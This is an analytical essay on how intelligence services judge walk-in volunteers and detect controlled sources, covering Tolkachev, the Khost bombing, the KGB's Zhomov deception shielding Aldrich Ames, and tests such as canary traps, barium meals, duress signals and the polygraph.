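In 1960, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began trying to contact Western intelligence in Moscow. According to Royden (2003), in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, he gave letters to two American students, a British businessman and a Canadian businessman over several months. He succeeded through another British businessman, Greville Wynne. The CIA and the British then ran him for little more than a year, so even a few months' delay may have lost them valuable intelligence. He told them about Soviet political and military plans, and his information on how the Soviets deployed missiles was critical to the United States in the Cuban missile crisis.

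Helms's endorsement of Gerber's study did not make headquarters eager to meet volunteers. Six years later, Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed radar for Soviet military aircraft, had to approach the Americans seven times:

| Date | What Tolkachev did | How the CIA responded |
|---|---|---|
| January 1977 | Left a note in the CIA station chief's car at a petrol station | Headquarters refused. He had given no name or sign of access, other operations were at a delicate stage, and the new Secretary of State was about to visit |
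| 3 February | Dropped a second note into the car | The earlier decision stood |
| Mid-February | Wrote that he was an engineer and understood the fear of a provocation | The station chief wanted to reply, but headquarters forbade it on counterintelligence grounds |
| May | Banged on the car | The station chief ignored him |
| December | Sent a letter with two pages on the electronics of a Soviet aircraft | Headquarters tentatively agreed to contact, then refused in January. The Soviets had just expelled an American, the CIA had withdrawn two officers the year before, and the sample was unlikely to do the USSR "grave damage" |
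| 16 February 1978 | Supplied more intelligence and most of his telephone number | Headquarters agreed, but two calls failed to reach him |
| 1 March | Handed over 11 pages, with his name, address and job | A CIA officer spoke to him by telephone on 5 March |

The CIA was afraid to contact Tolkachev because it could not identify him, and he did not dare identify himself on paper. In February 1978 he gave the CIA his telephone number without the last two digits. He then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, each showing one of the missing digits, while the wife of the new station chief, Gus Hathaway, drove past.

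Several of the reasons for refusing him had nothing to do with whether he was genuine. The Secretary of State's visit and the recent expulsions meant that being caught by a dangle would do more damage. Similarly, the Pentagon told the CIA in February 1978 that it badly wanted intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics, which meant that turning away someone who was offering it would be a greater loss.

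Even then, the CIA delayed meeting him. In August it left him instructions for secret writing, hidden in a construction worker's dirty mitten. The three letters he sent in reply persuaded senior managers that he was a genuine volunteer. CIA handwriting experts had judged him intelligent, self-disciplined and well suited to work as an agent, but a good dangle might have had the same qualities.

Tolkachev first met a case officer on New Year's Day 1979, nearly two years after his first approach, and handed over 91 pages of notes. A senior military reader reported that the notes agreed fully with existing photographs and intercepted messages, and that the new documentation was "of incalculable value". Military officials later said his information had saved them up to five years of research and development. He kept spying until the Soviets arrested him in 1985, and they executed him the following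 year. In his note of 1 March 1978, he had written that he would give up if he got no answer this time, and if he had, the CIA would never have learned the value of what it had refused.

Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist, had a similar experience in 1992. For years he had secretly taken notes from the KGB's foreign intelligence files. By the usual account, he took samples to an American embassy in the Baltic states, where CIA officers showed little interest because the papers were only copies. A fabricator could have written such notes, but would have struggled to include details that Western services could confirm. The British took Mitrokhin seriously and brought him, his family and his archive to Britain that November. His notes helped to identify Soviet agents in many countries, including Robert Lipka, a former clerk at the US National Security Agency. The United States lost less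 by refusing him than it might have, because the British shared the material.

### The bombing at Khost

Humam al-Balawi's case shows the harm that wrongly accepting someone can do, though he was not strictly a walk-in. He was a Jordanian doctor who wrote popular blogs supporting al-Qaeda under a false name, until Jordanian intelligence brought him in for interrogation in January 2009. He seemed to give way after three days, and a Jordanian officer, Ali bin Zeid, offered him large sums for information on al-Qaeda's leaders. Begoum had warned that an agent recruited under duress seldom really changes sides. But according to Garber's review of Joby Warrick's book *The Triple Agent*, Balawi himself proposed going to Pakistan's border region to spy.

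That autumn Balawi sent a video of himself with a close aide of Osama bin Laden. In November he reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, whom no Westerner had seen since 2002. His description of Zawahiri's health matched what the CIA knew. The agency corroborated other reports he sent from Pakistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA inquiry finds 'systemic breakdowns' in Afghan bombing that killed agents*.

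All this showed that Balawi had access to al-Qaeda, but not which side he was on. Filming one of the leaders' aides would have been easier for a man working for them than for a real spy, who would first have had to win their trust. Brookings' *The remarkable case of the triple agent and the bombing in Khost* describes Zawahiri as deliberately using scraps of information and video clips to build Balawi's credibility.

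Twenty-five days before the bombing, a Jordanian intelligence officer told his CIA counterpart in Jordan that Balawi might be a double agent, but the CIA officer did not tell headquarters or the team in Afghanistan. Warrick told PBS NewsHour's *Real-life thriller explores al-Qaida triple agent's CIA infiltration, bombing* that the agency could dismiss such warnings as infighting among the Jordanians. Darren LaBonte, the CIA officer who worked with bin Zeid, worried that the case involved too many people, that it was moving too fast and that Balawi was dictating the terms. Others suspected that Balawi was still a hardened terrorist but weighed this against the intelligence from him that the CIA had confirmed, according to Fox News' *CIA finds widespread security shortcomings led to Afghan attack*.

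No American had met Balawi before 30 December 2009, when he arrived at the CIA's base near Khost, in Afghanistan. He passed through three layers of security without being searched, partly because the CIA did not want the base's Afghan guards to do it. A group of officers had gathered to welcome him. As security men were about to search him, he detonated a bomb that killed seven CIA officers and contractors, including LaBonte, as well as bin Zeid and a driver.

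In October 2010 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, summarised an internal review in a message to staff, reprinted in full in Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010). The reviewers found that the agency had not fully vetted Balawi or taken enough security precautions. They blamed weaknesses in communications, documentation and management, as well as the intense determination to strike al-Qaeda, and did not blame any individual. Panetta approved 23 changes, including a counterintelligence cell to vet "high-risk/high-gain" sources. He told reporters that so many parts of the CIA had been involved that nobody seemed to know who was in charge.

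Charles Faddis, a retired case officer, told the Los Angeles Times that the failure to search Balawi was gross negligence, since officers routinely search an agent before a meeting and could have done it in the car. His criticism is hard to answer, because a search would have protected the officers even if they had completely misjudged Balawi, and would have done little harm if he had been genuine.

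### Where should a service set the threshold?

Suppose a service loses G by refusing a genuine volunteer and L by accepting a false one, and p is the chance that a particular volunteer is false. Accepting him is worthwhile if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, or equivalently if p is less than G ÷ (G + L). If G is four times L, the service should accept anyone who is less than 80% likely to be false. If L is nine times G, it should refuse anyone who is more than 10% likely to be false.

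The share of false volunteers affects how much it means to pass the screening. Suppose that the checks pass 80% of genuine volunteers and 20% of false ones:

| Of 100 volunteers | If 60 are false | If 95 are false |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, accepted | 32 | 4 |
| Genuine, refused | 8 | 1 |
| False, accepted | 12 | 19 |
| Chance that a volunteer who passes is false | 27% | 83% |

With an 80% threshold, the service should accept every volunteer who passes its checks if 60 volunteers are false, but none if 95 are, even though the checks are equally good in both cases.

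A service can also reduce L by moving in small steps. The mitten put much less at risk than a meeting, at which the KGB could have seized an officer. If a cautious first contact cuts L to a quarter of its size, the threshold rises from 80% to 94%, and a volunteer who is 83% likely to be false is worth a try. At Khost, the CIA instead greatly increased L by letting Balawi get close to so many officers before anyone had searched him.

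A service knows p only roughly, partly because it rarely learns the truth about the people it refuses, which is why Gerber's review was valuable. An officer in Moscow also has a personal reason to refuse volunteers, since he may be expelled for accepting a dangle but will probably never hear again of a genuine engineer he ignores. A recruiter whose promotion depends on a case has the opposite bias, and Redmond complained that after Angleton's time CIA officers refused to believe that their sources could be fabricators or under hostile control.

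### Volunteers by internet

The CIA now advertises for volunteers. It posted instructions in Russian in 2022 and opened a Telegram channel in May 2023 (CIA, 2023). Meduza's *CIA releases new video clip urging Russians to collaborate* (2024) describes a video, released in January 2024, that presents the thoughts of a disillusioned employee of Russian military intelligence. The agency released Mandarin videos about fictional Communist Party figures in May 2025 and another about a Chinese army officer in February 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *CIA makes new push to recruit Chinese military officers as informants*. In October 2026, a Cuban deputy foreign minister denounced the CIA's record after an American recruitment appeal, according to CGTN's *Cuba slams CIA's record following US recruitment appeal* (2026).

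A CIA official told CBS News that the agency's earlier Mandarin videos had "inspired new sources" and that more and more people with knowledge of China were volunteering through its dark web site (*CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*). The official gave no figures, and some of the new volunteers could be dangles.

The CIA has not explained publicly how it vets these people. In 2022 it asked Russians to send their full name, their job and the kind of information they had, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CIA invites Russians to get in touch but safety comes first* (2022). Those details cover identity and access, but an officer can't watch how someone behaves or give them a polygraph through a website. The CIA also asked for these details at the outset, whereas Tolkachev did not dare to write his down for more than a year.

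Russia's foreign ministry called the CIA's Telegram channel a "very convenient resource" for tracking would-be volunteers, according to Meduza's *Russian officials welcome CIA's new Telegram channel as 'convenient resource'* (2023). The statement may have been meant to frighten people off, but a hostile service can easily send its own people through the same channel, so the share of false volunteers may well be high. Reading a message puts no CIA officer in danger, so the agency can consider even very doubtful offers before it takes the risk of arranging a meeting. A genuine volunteer is in danger from his first message, so he needs a faster answer than the CIA gave Tolkachev.

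## How did the KGB use a false volunteer to protect Aldrich Ames?

In the late 1980s a KGB officer named Aleksandr Zhomov pretended to spy for the CIA so that he could give it a false explanation for the loss of its agents in Moscow. The CIA code-named him GTPROLOGUE. Most of his claims that the CIA could check were true. Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, pieced the case together from published sources, largely books by former CIA officers, because the original files are still secret.

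### The losses of 1985 and 1986

In 1985 Aldrich Ames headed the branch of the CIA's Soviet division that judged whether Soviet sources were genuine. On 16 April he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asking for $50,000 and describing two or three Soviets who had volunteered to the CIA. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he thought this information almost worthless, because the CIA believed that the KGB controlled all of them. He was using a true but minor secret to prove that he was genuine. The KGB paid, and on 13 June he gave it documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's best Soviet sources. He later said he had done this partly to get rid of the people most able to expose him.

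The Soviets arrested these agents quickly and executed at least ten. More than 20 operations collapsed, and Edward Lee Howard, the dismissed officer whom Yurchenko had exposed, could have betrayed fewer than half of them. The CIA's spy-catchers had assumed that the KGB would never draw attention to a mole by arresting everyone he named at once. Ames's handlers also knew that the arrests could expose him, and they told him they regretted them but that their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

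The KGB now needed to give the CIA some other explanation. CIA officers were already considering mistakes by the agents and their case officers, a technical penetration such as bugging, and a mole. Early in 1986 a senior official had told the director, William Casey, that problems within each case could explain its failure.

The KGB encouraged every explanation for the CIA's lost agents except a mole. Between March and October 1986, an anonymous "Mister X", supposedly a KGB officer, sent six letters to a CIA officer in Bonn, blaming one of the losses on a technical penetration of the CIA's Moscow station. The KGB also arrested one agent and then had him contact someone in the United States as if he were free and well. Zhomov's task was to support the remaining explanation, that brilliant KGB surveillance and careless CIA work had exposed the agents. Some CIA officers in Moscow already feared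 that the KGB could follow them without being seen.

### The approach on the train

In December 1986 Valentin Klimenko, who ran the KGB department that worked against Americans in Moscow, gave Zhomov a month to plan "something special" for the CIA. Zhomov was 32, had served in the KGB for ten years and spoke almost perfect English. He really did supervise the teams that followed CIA officers around the city. Choosing him exploited the CIA's rule of thumb about staff officers, which Orleans thinks Ames had probably revealed to the KGB. Ames certainly coached his handlers at some point on how to make their dangles more convincing.

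One night in May 1987, on the Red Arrow, the overnight train from Moscow to Leningrad, Zhomov passed some papers to Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief, who often took that train. They included recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note. In it, Zhomov described his job accurately but did not give his name. He wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he wanted to go to America. He also dictated how they would communicate:

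1. On Friday nights Downing would park at one of several restaurants or cinemas and go inside, leaving the car unlocked and his briefcase in it.
2. Zhomov would get into the car, on the pretext of searching the briefcase for diplomatic mail, and leave documents there.
3. If Downing had a message for him, he would leave it in the briefcase in a specially marked envelope.

The train remained available as a second way to pass papers.

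This plan prevented the CIA from questioning Zhomov at length. Meetings with agents in Moscow could rarely last more than about seven minutes in any case. If Downing asked for a longer one elsewhere in the country, Zhomov could answer that his own men would notice his absence. They could not meet abroad either, because officers in his part of the KGB had no professional reason to travel. The plan also let the KGB decide when the two men made contact. Downing spent every Friday night at one of the sites, but Zhomov came only about once a month, and never on a predictable Friday.

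None of this proved that Zhomov was a dangle, since a genuine volunteer with his job would have had the same excuse for being near Downing's car and the same reasons to avoid a long meeting.

### A forecast the KGB could make come true

In June 1987 Zhomov delivered documents describing a KGB plan to send the Moscow station a series of attractive false volunteers, to keep its officers too busy to deal with real ones. The first arrived in July, and more who matched his descriptions followed over the next four months.

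The forecast was secret, specific and correct, and a man in Zhomov's position could plausibly have known what it contained. But the KGB could make it correct by carrying out its own plan. A genuine source who had seen the plan would have predicted the same events as a controlled one, so by Bayes' rule the fact that they happened could not help the CIA tell the two apart. It showed only that Zhomov, or someone supplying him, had access to the KGB's plans.

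Orleans calls the campaign costly, and it must have taken up a lot of KGB officers' time. But the KGB gave away very little secret information. It lost nothing important if the CIA recognised these volunteers as false, whereas it had lost working microphones because of Nosenko's disclosures.

If the station had turned all the volunteers away, the KGB might have asked who had warned the station. To protect Zhomov, the leaders of the CIA's Soviet division therefore ordered the station to run them as if it believed they were genuine. The volunteers soon took up most of the station officers' time, although the CIA knew they would produce no reliable intelligence. Zhomov had said that the KGB wanted to keep the station busy, and the KGB succeeded largely because the CIA was acting on his warning.

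The warning also harmed at least one genuine source. In 1989 the CIA discarded reports from Sergey Fedorenko, a former academic whom the Soviets had allowed to leave the country. It apparently did so because Zhomov's information about dangles made Fedorenko look like one. Ames was among the few CIA officers who disagreed.

### The true list with a false explanation

Zhomov also gave Downing a complete and accurate list of the agents the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, including what had happened to each. He attributed every loss to the KGB's skill and the CIA's poor tradecraft. He included the KGB's assessments of Downing and his predecessor with the list.

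The KGB could safely tell the truth about these agents because they were already dead or under arrest. The CIA knew about many of the losses and could check those names, but it could not independently check how the KGB had caught the agents, which was the only thing Zhomov needed to lie about.

Accounts differ on when this happened. Orleans says Zhomov delivered the list after establishing his credibility, yet dates it to June, apparently June 1987, before the first of the predicted volunteers had arrived. Sandra Grimes and Jeanne Vertefeuille, who worked on the CIA's search for the mole, date the start of the case to June 1988. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that an unnamed KGB officer gave the CIA information in June 1988 blaming poor tradecraft for the losses. That sounds like Zhomov, although the committee mentions only five cases. He may have first approached Downing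 in 1987 and delivered the list a year later, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

### How the CIA handled its doubts

Burton Gerber, whose review of rejected volunteers had helped make the CIA less suspicious, was running the Soviet division when Zhomov appeared. He and his deputy, Paul Redmond, distrusted Zhomov from the start because he had turned up at just the right time, in just the right job, to answer the question that worried them most. They decided to run him anyway. If he was genuine, he would be valuable, and if he was a dangle, his reports would show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe.

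This made sense as long as someone recognised that a controlled source who insisted that surveillance had caused the losses would be a sign that the KGB was hiding another cause. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that even when investigators recognised one of the KGB's diversions, they did not seem to get any closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting a mole. The CIA also spent the station's time on false volunteers to protect Zhomov as though he were genuine. Running known or suspected dangles was also risky because some reports from controlled Soviet sources reached American policymakers.

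Counterintelligence officers investigating the losses wanted to ask Zhomov hard questions. Some of the division's leaders resisted because, according to Orleans, they feared pressing him would "make him mad". When the CIA did send test questions, the officers found his answers "vague or improbable". He said he was saving his most sensitive information until he was safely out of the country. After the forecast and the list, he never again supplied anything certain to hurt the KGB.

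In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, who had worked in the same KGB directorate, defected to the FBI in New Jersey. CIA officers showed him a photograph of GTPROLOGUE, and he recognised Zhomov. He didn't know that Zhomov was a double agent, but he said that Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter, which contradicted part of Zhomov's stated motive. This evidence was useful because it came from someone outside the operation, though Zhomov might have hidden a failing marriage from his colleagues.

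By April 1990 five people at CIA headquarters had access to the case. They took an informal vote after each exchange between Zhomov and Mike Cline, who had replaced Downing in Moscow, and a majority judged Zhomov genuine in only about half of the votes. After three years, they still could not tell from their evidence whether he was genuine.

The KGB had better information about its opponent. In 1990 Ames warned his handlers that the CIA had a source called GTPROLOGUE, evidently not knowing that the KGB controlled the source. A handler assured Ames that the man would not betray him. Orleans suggests that the KGB could check whether Ames still had access and was still being open with it by comparing what he reported with what it already knew about the operation.

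### The "no exit" test

The CIA finally decided to offer Zhomov the escape he said he wanted. Milt Bearden, who had succeeded Gerber in 1989, recommended the plan, and Richard Stolz, the head of the clandestine service, approved it on 5 April 1990. Officers called the plan a "no exit" approach. Zhomov had been putting off difficult questions until he was out of the Soviet Union, and a real offer would remove that excuse. To keep up the pretence, the KGB would have had to let an officer who knew its surveillance operations in Moscow travel to the West, where the CIA could question him for months and he might really defect.

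Zhomov had already agreed in principle and sent passport photographs. CIA technicians altered an American passport for him, and the station left it at a hiding place in Moscow. He was to leave for Estonia on 10 July and take a ferry to Helsinki.

By 14 July he had not arrived. That night Cline and his wife took the Red Arrow in case he tried to reach them, and a man who may have been Zhomov slipped her a note. Its writer was furious. He said the identity the CIA had provided was too risky to use, and that he would have to lie low and would get in touch when it was safe. In Leningrad the Clines were under especially heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was plainly visible among the watchers. The division's leaders concluded that the KGB had controlled him all along, and the case was effectively over.

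Zhomov's failure to come did not prove that he was controlled, because a genuine agent might have lost his nerve or distrusted the passport. Suppose the officers began with an even chance that he was controlled. If a controlled man would never come, and a genuine one would fail to come 30% of the time, his absence would raise the chance that he was controlled to about 77%. His arrival would have been much stronger evidence that he was genuine. Watching the station chief was not suspicious in itself, since that was Zhomov's job, but a man who intended to lie low had little reason to make himself conspicuous.

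The test also cost the CIA something, because the KGB now had one of its altered passports and knew one of its escape routes.

### Which signs did the CIA miss?

Orleans identifies six warning signs, and stresses that any of them might also appear in a genuine case. Each had a possible innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Zhomov claimed limited access to information that should have been easy for him to get | He was keeping his best material until he was safe |
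| He answered test questions poorly, and the CIA had few other ways to test him | A briefcase in Moscow is a poor way to question anyone |
| He controlled the timing and method of every contact | A surveillance officer knew best what was safe |
| His motive was weak, and he never asked when he could leave | He hid his unhappiness from colleagues and was afraid to press for a date |
| He could answer exactly the question the CIA was asking | Someone in his job might well know the answer |
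| A KGB blunder exposed two of the predicted false volunteers | The KGB was often clumsy |

The first three signs are weak evidence, since the dangers of spying in Moscow could explain all of them. His failure to ask when he could leave is harder to explain, since he was spying in order to escape. The blunder should also have troubled the CIA more than it did. Officers in Moscow seem to have blamed it on the KGB's usual poor tradecraft, but Zhomov was telling them that the same part of the KGB had recently become skilled enough to catch nearly all their agents.

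Orleans thinks "the hunger", a case officer's desire for a spectacular success, may have softened the CIA's scrutiny. But he points out that nobody in the division accepted Zhomov's explanation of the losses as fact. The division's leaders had doubts throughout, though for a long time they did not put Zhomov to a test he could not evade.

The amount the CIA paid him is unknown. Grimes and Vertefeuille mention "a good deal of money", while other writers put it at $1 million or more, supposedly from a joint CIA and FBI programme that offered KGB officers money for information about the losses. Orleans considers that unproven and suspects it rests on little more than the order of events. Klimenko published his own account in 2018, but Orleans does not rely on it because it contradicts the English-language sources on several important points and nobody else has confirmed his version of them.

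### How far did the operation delay the discovery of Ames?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls Zhomov's approach in June 1988 the KGB's most elaborate diversion and says that analysing it took much of the next two years. In the autumn of 1989, investigators were still studying his information and still disagreed about whether a mole or a technical penetration had caused the losses. The idea that each case had failed through its own faults predated Zhomov's operation, but he gave them another reason not to discard it.

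However, the FBI's own counterintelligence experts were already convinced by 1988 that a mole was responsible, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997). The best evidence against Ames also existed by then. His bank records showed large cash deposits, usually made on the business day after he met a Soviet diplomat. Nobody asked for those records until the summer of 1992.

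Investigators had many other distractions, most of which the KGB had not arranged. In 1987 they spent months on Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard who had been involved with the KGB in Moscow but turned out not to have let its officers into the embassy. Then they spent a year on a CIA employee whose unexplained money came from a spouse's inheritance. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames, too, was living beyond his means, and the CIA soon learned that he had bought a $540,000 house with no mortgage. But the only investigator on the case left in January for a two-month training course, and no one took over his work. When he returned, his superiors gave him other leads to follow.

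The operation also cannot explain why Ames remained free for more than three and a half years after it ended. The CIA and FBI did not begin a joint search until 1991. In August 1992 a member of the team matched Ames's deposits to his meetings, and in March 1993 the team reported that there was almost certainly a mole. Its report also analysed the KGB's attempts to divert attention from him, so the deception eventually became part of the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* (1994) reports that information from a former Communist intelligence officer helped the FBI focus on Ames in May 1993. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. He received a life sentence and died in prison in January 2026.

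Orleans finds no evidence that Zhomov persuaded the CIA that surveillance was a more likely cause than a mole, though Zhomov may have delayed the investigation, which may have been all the KGB wanted. Nobody can say by how much, because the same few investigators were dealing with so many other leads, but it was probably a small part of the total delay. The CIA Inspector General concluded in 1994 that it took so long to catch Ames "not because he was careful and crafty, but because the Agency effort was inadequate".

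## Which tests can show that a source is controlled?

The KGB ran Zhomov in Moscow, where the CIA could not use most of its usual tests. Orleans lists six: corroborating a source's reports, setting him specific tasks, collecting intelligence about him, giving him a polygraph test, watching him, and asking someone inside the opposing service about him. Services that suspect a leak among their own people also use canary traps and barium meals. Nearly all these tests are meant to detect a leak, hostile control or a false statement. Few can detect an omission, although Begoum defines a double agent by what he withholds.

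### Canary traps

The Daily Omnivore's *Canary Trap* (2012) credits the novelist Tom Clancy with coining the term "canary trap" in *Patriot Games*, though the technique is older. In its simplest form, an officer finds places in a document where either of two wordings would do, such as "large" or "big", and gives each reader a different combination. Since *k* independent choices produce 2^k different copies, seven choices are enough for 128 readers. If a newspaper prints the text, the officer checks which wordings it contains and looks up who had that copy.

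A leak seldom contains the whole text, and a quotation that includes only three of the seven choices leaves 16 suspects. Clancy's hero allows for this by writing six versions of each summary paragraph, which gives him over a thousand combinations for only 96 copies. If a journalist quotes two of those paragraphs, about three copies will match, and a third paragraph will usually identify the leaked copy.

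Marks can also be hidden in the layout, such as in the spacing between words. The Intercept (2022) points out that a leaker can remove these by retyping the document. Differences in wording between copies survive retyping but not paraphrasing. A different date or figure in each copy would survive both, but most honest readers would then be working from wrong information.

Two readers who compare their copies can see where the wordings differ and mix them. If all 128 combinations are in use, any mixture that differs from both their copies will exactly match a third reader's, and the trap will identify the wrong person. The remedy is to use far more choices than are needed to give each reader a unique copy. With 40 choices, set at random for each reader, two colluders who mix their copies evenly will each match the leaked text in about 30 places, while an innocent reader will match it in about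 20.

Readers who know about the trap may decide not to leak, so its users try to hide it. The Intercept describes one way to do this with a group email address. The sender puts one employee in the group, emails the message, then replaces him with the next employee and sends a slightly different version. Each employee thinks that everyone received the same message and that it is safe to pass on.

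Even a perfect match shows only which copy was leaked, not who leaked it, since a colleague may have photographed it on someone's desk. The officer also has to see the leaked version, so the method works much better for leaks to the press, which are published, than for moles, whose material a foreign service keeps locked in a safe.

### Barium meals

A barium meal is the chalky liquid that patients swallow so that their insides show up on an X-ray. In counterintelligence, the planted information need not be a document, and the officer watches what the opponent does with it:

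1. He chooses something that would make the opponent act visibly, such as a story that an agent has left film in a certain hollow tree.
2. He tells one suspect and records everyone else who could know.
3. He watches the tree, and also a similar one that nobody has mentioned.
4. If someone searches only the first tree, he repeats the test with a different story.

The second tree and the repetition guard against false alarms. Suppose something suspicious has a 5% chance of happening at the site by coincidence. An officer who tests ten innocent people once each has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If he requires two positive results in a row, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

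American codebreakers used the same idea before the Battle of Midway in 1942. They thought that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the island send an unencrypted report that its water plant had failed. The Japanese soon told their own forces that AF was short of water. This test identified a place rather than a spy, but it shows that the method requires some way to see the opponent's reaction. Begoum describes a version in which a service passes material through a double agent to try to provoke the other side into acting, and watches for the reaction through a separate operation.

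If the opponent doesn't react, the officer learns less. The opponent may have doubted the story, or may have ignored it to protect his source, as the KGB did when it left Felfe's victims alone. A reaction is ambiguous too, because the opponent could have learned the story by tapping a loyal man's telephone rather than from a traitor.

Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer who had spent years hunting for Soviet agents among his colleagues, presented barium meals as standard practice in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987). He is a poor witness, so his book is weak evidence of how well they worked, though the logic of the test doesn't depend on him. In a BBC interview the next year, he admitted that he had greatly exaggerated the book's most famous story, about 30 MI5 officers plotting against the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson. He also never proved his belief that Roger Hollis, a former head of MI5,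 was a Soviet agent.

### Redmond's four methods

Orleans finds four methods in Paul Redmond's account of how to validate a source where meetings are restricted. The best is to have an agent inside the opposing service who may know whether it controls the source. But services tell very few of their own people about such operations, so a source may be controlled even if the agent has heard nothing about it. The defector Papushin, for example, had no idea that his former colleague Zhomov was a double agent.

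A service can also consider the value of the source's reports. This test depends on how much the opponent is willing to give away, and the Soviets were unusually reluctant. Aldrich Ames said after his arrest that nobody in the Soviet military would approve releasing even a worthless document to the West, for fear that a tribunal would later call it treason. KGB officers who ran double agents had similar fears. Valuable material was therefore fairly good evidence that a Soviet source was genuine, until the KGB relaxed its rules for Zhomov.

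How the case began is another clue. Zhomov immediately offered to spy and brought a complete plan for staying in touch. According to Orleans, officers in the KGB's own foreign directorate would have recognised both as typical of a dangle. However, a careful and desperate volunteer might do the same, so these signs can justify more testing but can't settle whether a source is controlled.

Redmond's remaining method is corroboration by other sources, and its value depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of three sources is right 80% of the time. If they are independent and all agree, the chance that the claim is true is over 98%. If they all got it from the same person, the chance is still 80%. An officer must therefore trace each report back to its origin and ask whether one person or one hostile service could have started them all.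 Heuer's litmus test, which judges a new source by an established one, also depends on the two being independent.

### Duress signals and the Netherlands operation

A service can give its agents a secret signal to send if they come under enemy control. Begoum writes that some captured Soviet, British and German agents managed to send such signals during the Second World War, even when the enemy controlled all their communications. Signals from agents in the Netherlands reached London, but officers there ignored them.

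Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, parachuted the radio operator Huub Lauwers into the Netherlands in November 1941. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, his security check was to make a deliberate mistake in the sixteenth letter of each message, or in a multiple of sixteen. If the Germans caught him, he could give up his code and transmit for them, provided he left out the mistake.

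The Germans arrested him on 6 March 1942 with three coded messages he had not yet sent. He told them, falsely, that his check was to misspell "stop" as "stip" or "step". The three messages went out in mid-March with the real check still in them, so London received correct checks from a prisoner. On 19 March he sent the first message the Germans had written and left the real check out.

MI6, which then received SOE's radio messages, noticed that Lauwers's security check was not correct and told SOE. Lauwers had included the check correctly in all 17 of his messages before his arrest, but Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed the error on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or the weather. At the end of the month Blizard sent another agent, who landed among Germans posing as the resistance.

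London made a worse mistake with Han Jordaan, an operator whom the Germans caught that spring. When they sent a message in his name without his security check, London told him to teach another operator about security checks and reminded him not to forget his own. The Germans now knew that he had one, and they more or less forced him to reveal it.

SOE in London had some reasons to discount a missing security check. The agents' weak transmitters garbled many messages, and the check might be a single wrong letter. Clerks often did not decode the part of the message that contained it. SOE thought the system was crude and mostly judged messages by their content, which seemed reliable.

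But London looked into each missing check separately and never counted them up. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the Germans had captured a given operator, and that a free operator's check was missing 20% of the time. One missing check would raise the chance of capture to 21%, which an official might explain away. Five in a row would raise it to over 99%. Bad conditions can last for several messages, which makes the real figure lower, but Lauwers went on sending without a correct check until November.

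MI6 had already shown that the signal could work when it broke off contact with a captured operator, Willem van der Reyden, after he omitted his check. Joseph Schreieder, the German police official in the operation, wrote that Van der Reyden then gave away the code and check of another operator, whom the Germans also caught. CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note on captured German papers, finds evidence for Schreieder's version. The memoirs of his Abwehr partner, Hermann Giskes, omit the story and disagree with Schreieder's book on much else.

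*Leo Marks' 1998 talk about WW2 SOE code-making and breaking*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, says that the Gestapo could torture an agent into revealing his distress signal as well as his code. A correct security check was therefore weak evidence that an agent was free, though a missing one was a strong warning that he had been caught.

Marks, SOE's head of codes, later described two better clues. Messages from agents in other countries were full of coding mistakes, because the agents were frightened and worked in bad light, but the Dutch messages had none. He therefore sent one operator a message so garbled that a German codebreaker could read it but an ordinary agent could not, and he got a sensible reply. A controlled source may fail a test by doing too well, just as a dangle may remember minor details better than a genuine volunteer. Marks reported his suspicions in January 1943,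 but months passed before anyone acted.

The Germans also arranged for London to receive corroboration from other sources. According to Time's *Books*, a review of Giskes's memoirs, he placed stories of invented exploits in Dutch newspapers, blew up a barge full of junk at Rotterdam, and sent some shot-down British airmen home through Spain, secretly escorted by German agents. The airmen could honestly say that the escape line worked.

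*Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002), a review of M. R. D. Foot's official history, reports that the Germans had captured more than 50 agents and controlled 18 transmitters by the time the parachute drops stopped in 1943. *Time* gives 54 agents, of whom the Nazis executed 47, although Giskes had promised Lauwers that they would live. Other counts give 50 dead.

Two of the prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped in 1943 and eventually reached London. They should have been the independent witnesses SOE lacked, but Giskes, posing as another agent, had already sent a message that the two men now worked for the Germans. The British locked them up until after the Normandy landings.

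Many Dutch people later believed that London had knowingly sacrificed the agents as part of a larger deception. Foot, who had full access to the surviving official papers, rejected this. As Judd summarises him, SOE's staff did not want to believe the worst, were under pressure to produce results, and had trained many of the agents badly for conditions the staff did not understand. SOE's leaders were also paying more attention to other countries. Hugh van der Mandele, an economist who has written about the affair, suggests that a psychologist would call it tunnel vision. He adds that other SOE sections missed similar signs, which counts against a special plot in the Dutch section.

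A duress signal helps only if the agent wants to warn his service. A dangled agent does not, so he will include every security check correctly.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure as he answers questions. In the most common method, the examiner compares his reactions to questions about the suspected deception with his reactions to questions that would make most people uneasy, such as whether he has ever lied to a friend. The examiner treats stronger reactions to the first set as a sign of deception. But these reactions are signs of arousal, which fear of a false accusation can also cause.

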